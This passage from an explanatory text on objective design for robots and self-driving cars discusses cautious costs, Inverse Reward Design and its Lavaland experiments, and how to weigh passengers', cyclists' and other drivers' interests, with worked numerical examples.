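Here $J_w$ is the cost under one plausible set of weights $w$, and $\kappa$ sets how much disagreement between the cost estimates raises the cautious cost. In the example with 1,000 unfamiliar manoeuvres, the lowest average estimated cost is about 8.8. With a standard deviation of 1 and $\kappa = 3$, that manoeuvre's cautious cost is 11.8, so the planner keeps the familiar manoeuvre, which has a cost of 10.

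The cautious cost protects against an optimiser exploiting errors, provided the planner knows where its estimates are unreliable. If the planner put the worse manoeuvre's standard deviation at 0.2, that manoeuvre's cautious cost would be only 9.4 and the planner would choose it. Comparing several learned objectives can also miss an error, because objectives that have all learned the same false cue will agree. Tien and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar motion failed, which is a warning against trusting a learned measure of unfamiliarity.

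### Treating the objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive the uncertainty from the conditions in which a designer wrote the objective. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, instead of as a complete definition. Their main assumption is that designers tend to choose rewards that produce good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If $\tilde w$ are the written reward weights, $w^*$ the intended ones and $M$ that environment, then

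$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\tau)\,]\big)$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ are the features of a trajectory, and the average covers the trajectories that the robot would follow in $M$ using $\tilde w$. A higher $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w^*$.

Suppose designers test the delivery robot in a dry building and write no cost for wet floors. In another building, crossing 2 m of wet floor shortens the path by 3 m. The tests contained no evidence about wet floors, so a metre of wet floor might be as bad as 10 extra metres of path, make no difference, or be as good as saving 10 metres. If these are equally likely, the average cost is zero, and a planner that uses the average crosses the wet floor. A planner that assumes the worst case adds 20 m for the wet floor, which outweighs the 3 m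 saved, so it takes the longer route. Inverse Reward Design identifies the uncertainty, but the robot needs a cautious planner to act on it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid with grass, dirt, targets and lava. The designer's environment had no lava, so the written reward did not penalise it. A robot that followed the reward exactly as written drove through lava, while the cautious robot went round it. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed gave conflicting readings, and the cautious robot went to the target on which they still agreed. This behaviour directly addresses causal confusion, because the robot avoids relying on a distinction that was never tested in its original environment.

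*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes two forms of caution, taking the worst case for the whole trajectory or for each state separately. Suppose one plausible objective gives the two halves of a trajectory penalties of 1 and 5, and another gives them 5 and 1. The worst total is 6, but adding the worst penalty for each half gives 10, which neither objective would produce. Judging each state separately is therefore more cautious and more likely to stop the robot.

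The method needs a list of possible intentions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that this list can be wider than the set of rewards the designer could have written. The method also assumes that the robot's behaviour in the original environment was acceptable. If colleagues who were used to the robot tolerated close passes during testing, the method would treat those passes as intended. Roads are a harder setting than Lavaland because almost every trip includes something new, and a car that avoided everything unfamiliar would often freeze.

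### Whose judgement should count?

None of these protections determines whose feedback the objective should follow. Passengers are the easiest people to ask, but they can feel safe while the car endangers someone else. An objective based only on passengers' feedback would protect a cyclist only as far as passengers noticed the danger and cared about it.

One alternative is to ask everyone affected. The ratings below, for a car that comes up behind a cyclist, are invented and use a scale from 0 to 10.

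| Manoeuvre | Passenger | Cyclist | Driver behind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at once with 0.8 m | 9 | 2 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Wait, then pass with 1.5 m | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Stay behind | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3.7 |

Averaging selects the close pass because two people's convenience outweighs the cyclist's fear. The imbalance grows as more people benefit. If everyone counted equally, 40 bus passengers who each gained half a point would outweigh a cyclist who lost all ten points.

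A minimum guarantee prevents this. If every group must give the manoeuvre a score of at least 4, only waiting and then passing with 1.5 m of clearance qualifies. But a guarantee based on ratings is vulnerable to exaggeration. If the driver behind gave zero to both slower manoeuvres, nothing would meet the minimum, and choosing the one whose lowest score is highest would bring back the close pass. For safety, it would be better to limit the measured risk to each group, because an impatient driver can't change that risk by exaggerating.

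A publicly set rule, such as a minimum clearance of 1.5 m, also excludes the close pass. It protects cyclists who underestimate the danger, and anyone can check whether a car obeyed it. But the rule is crude, because 1.5 m may be ample at 20 km/h and frightening at 80 km/h. Lawmakers could also give too little priority to cyclists, who are a minority in many places, but people could at least challenge their decision, which they usually can't do with a weight inside a company's planner.

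The 2025 proposal by Suryana and colleagues to score trajectories by several people's reasons is a form of averaging. If $S_i(\tau)$ is how well a trajectory serves person $i$, the total is

$$S(\tau) = B(w)\sum_i w_i\,S_i(\tau)$$

The *balance function* $B(w)$ is 1 when everyone has equal weight and falls to zero when anyone has none. Suryana and colleagues intend it to ensure fair representation, but it depends only on the weights, so for any given weights it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. It can't change which trajectory scores highest unless it makes every score zero. Giving a cyclist a tiny weight would lower every score, but the cyclist would still have almost no influence on the choice. In their simulation, the small-gap overtake won even with equal weights, so guaranteeing fair representation would require a minimum for each $S_i(\tau)$.

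The proposal is more useful for inspection. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a regulator could work out which weights would explain a car's choice without seeing the company's source code. However, even small changes in the weights can abruptly change the car's choice, and the researchers leave open how to set the weights.

Passengers have chosen to ride in the car, but a cyclist on the same road has not agreed to extra risk for the passengers' convenience. This is a good reason to publicly set limits on risk to others and use passengers' feedback only within those limits.
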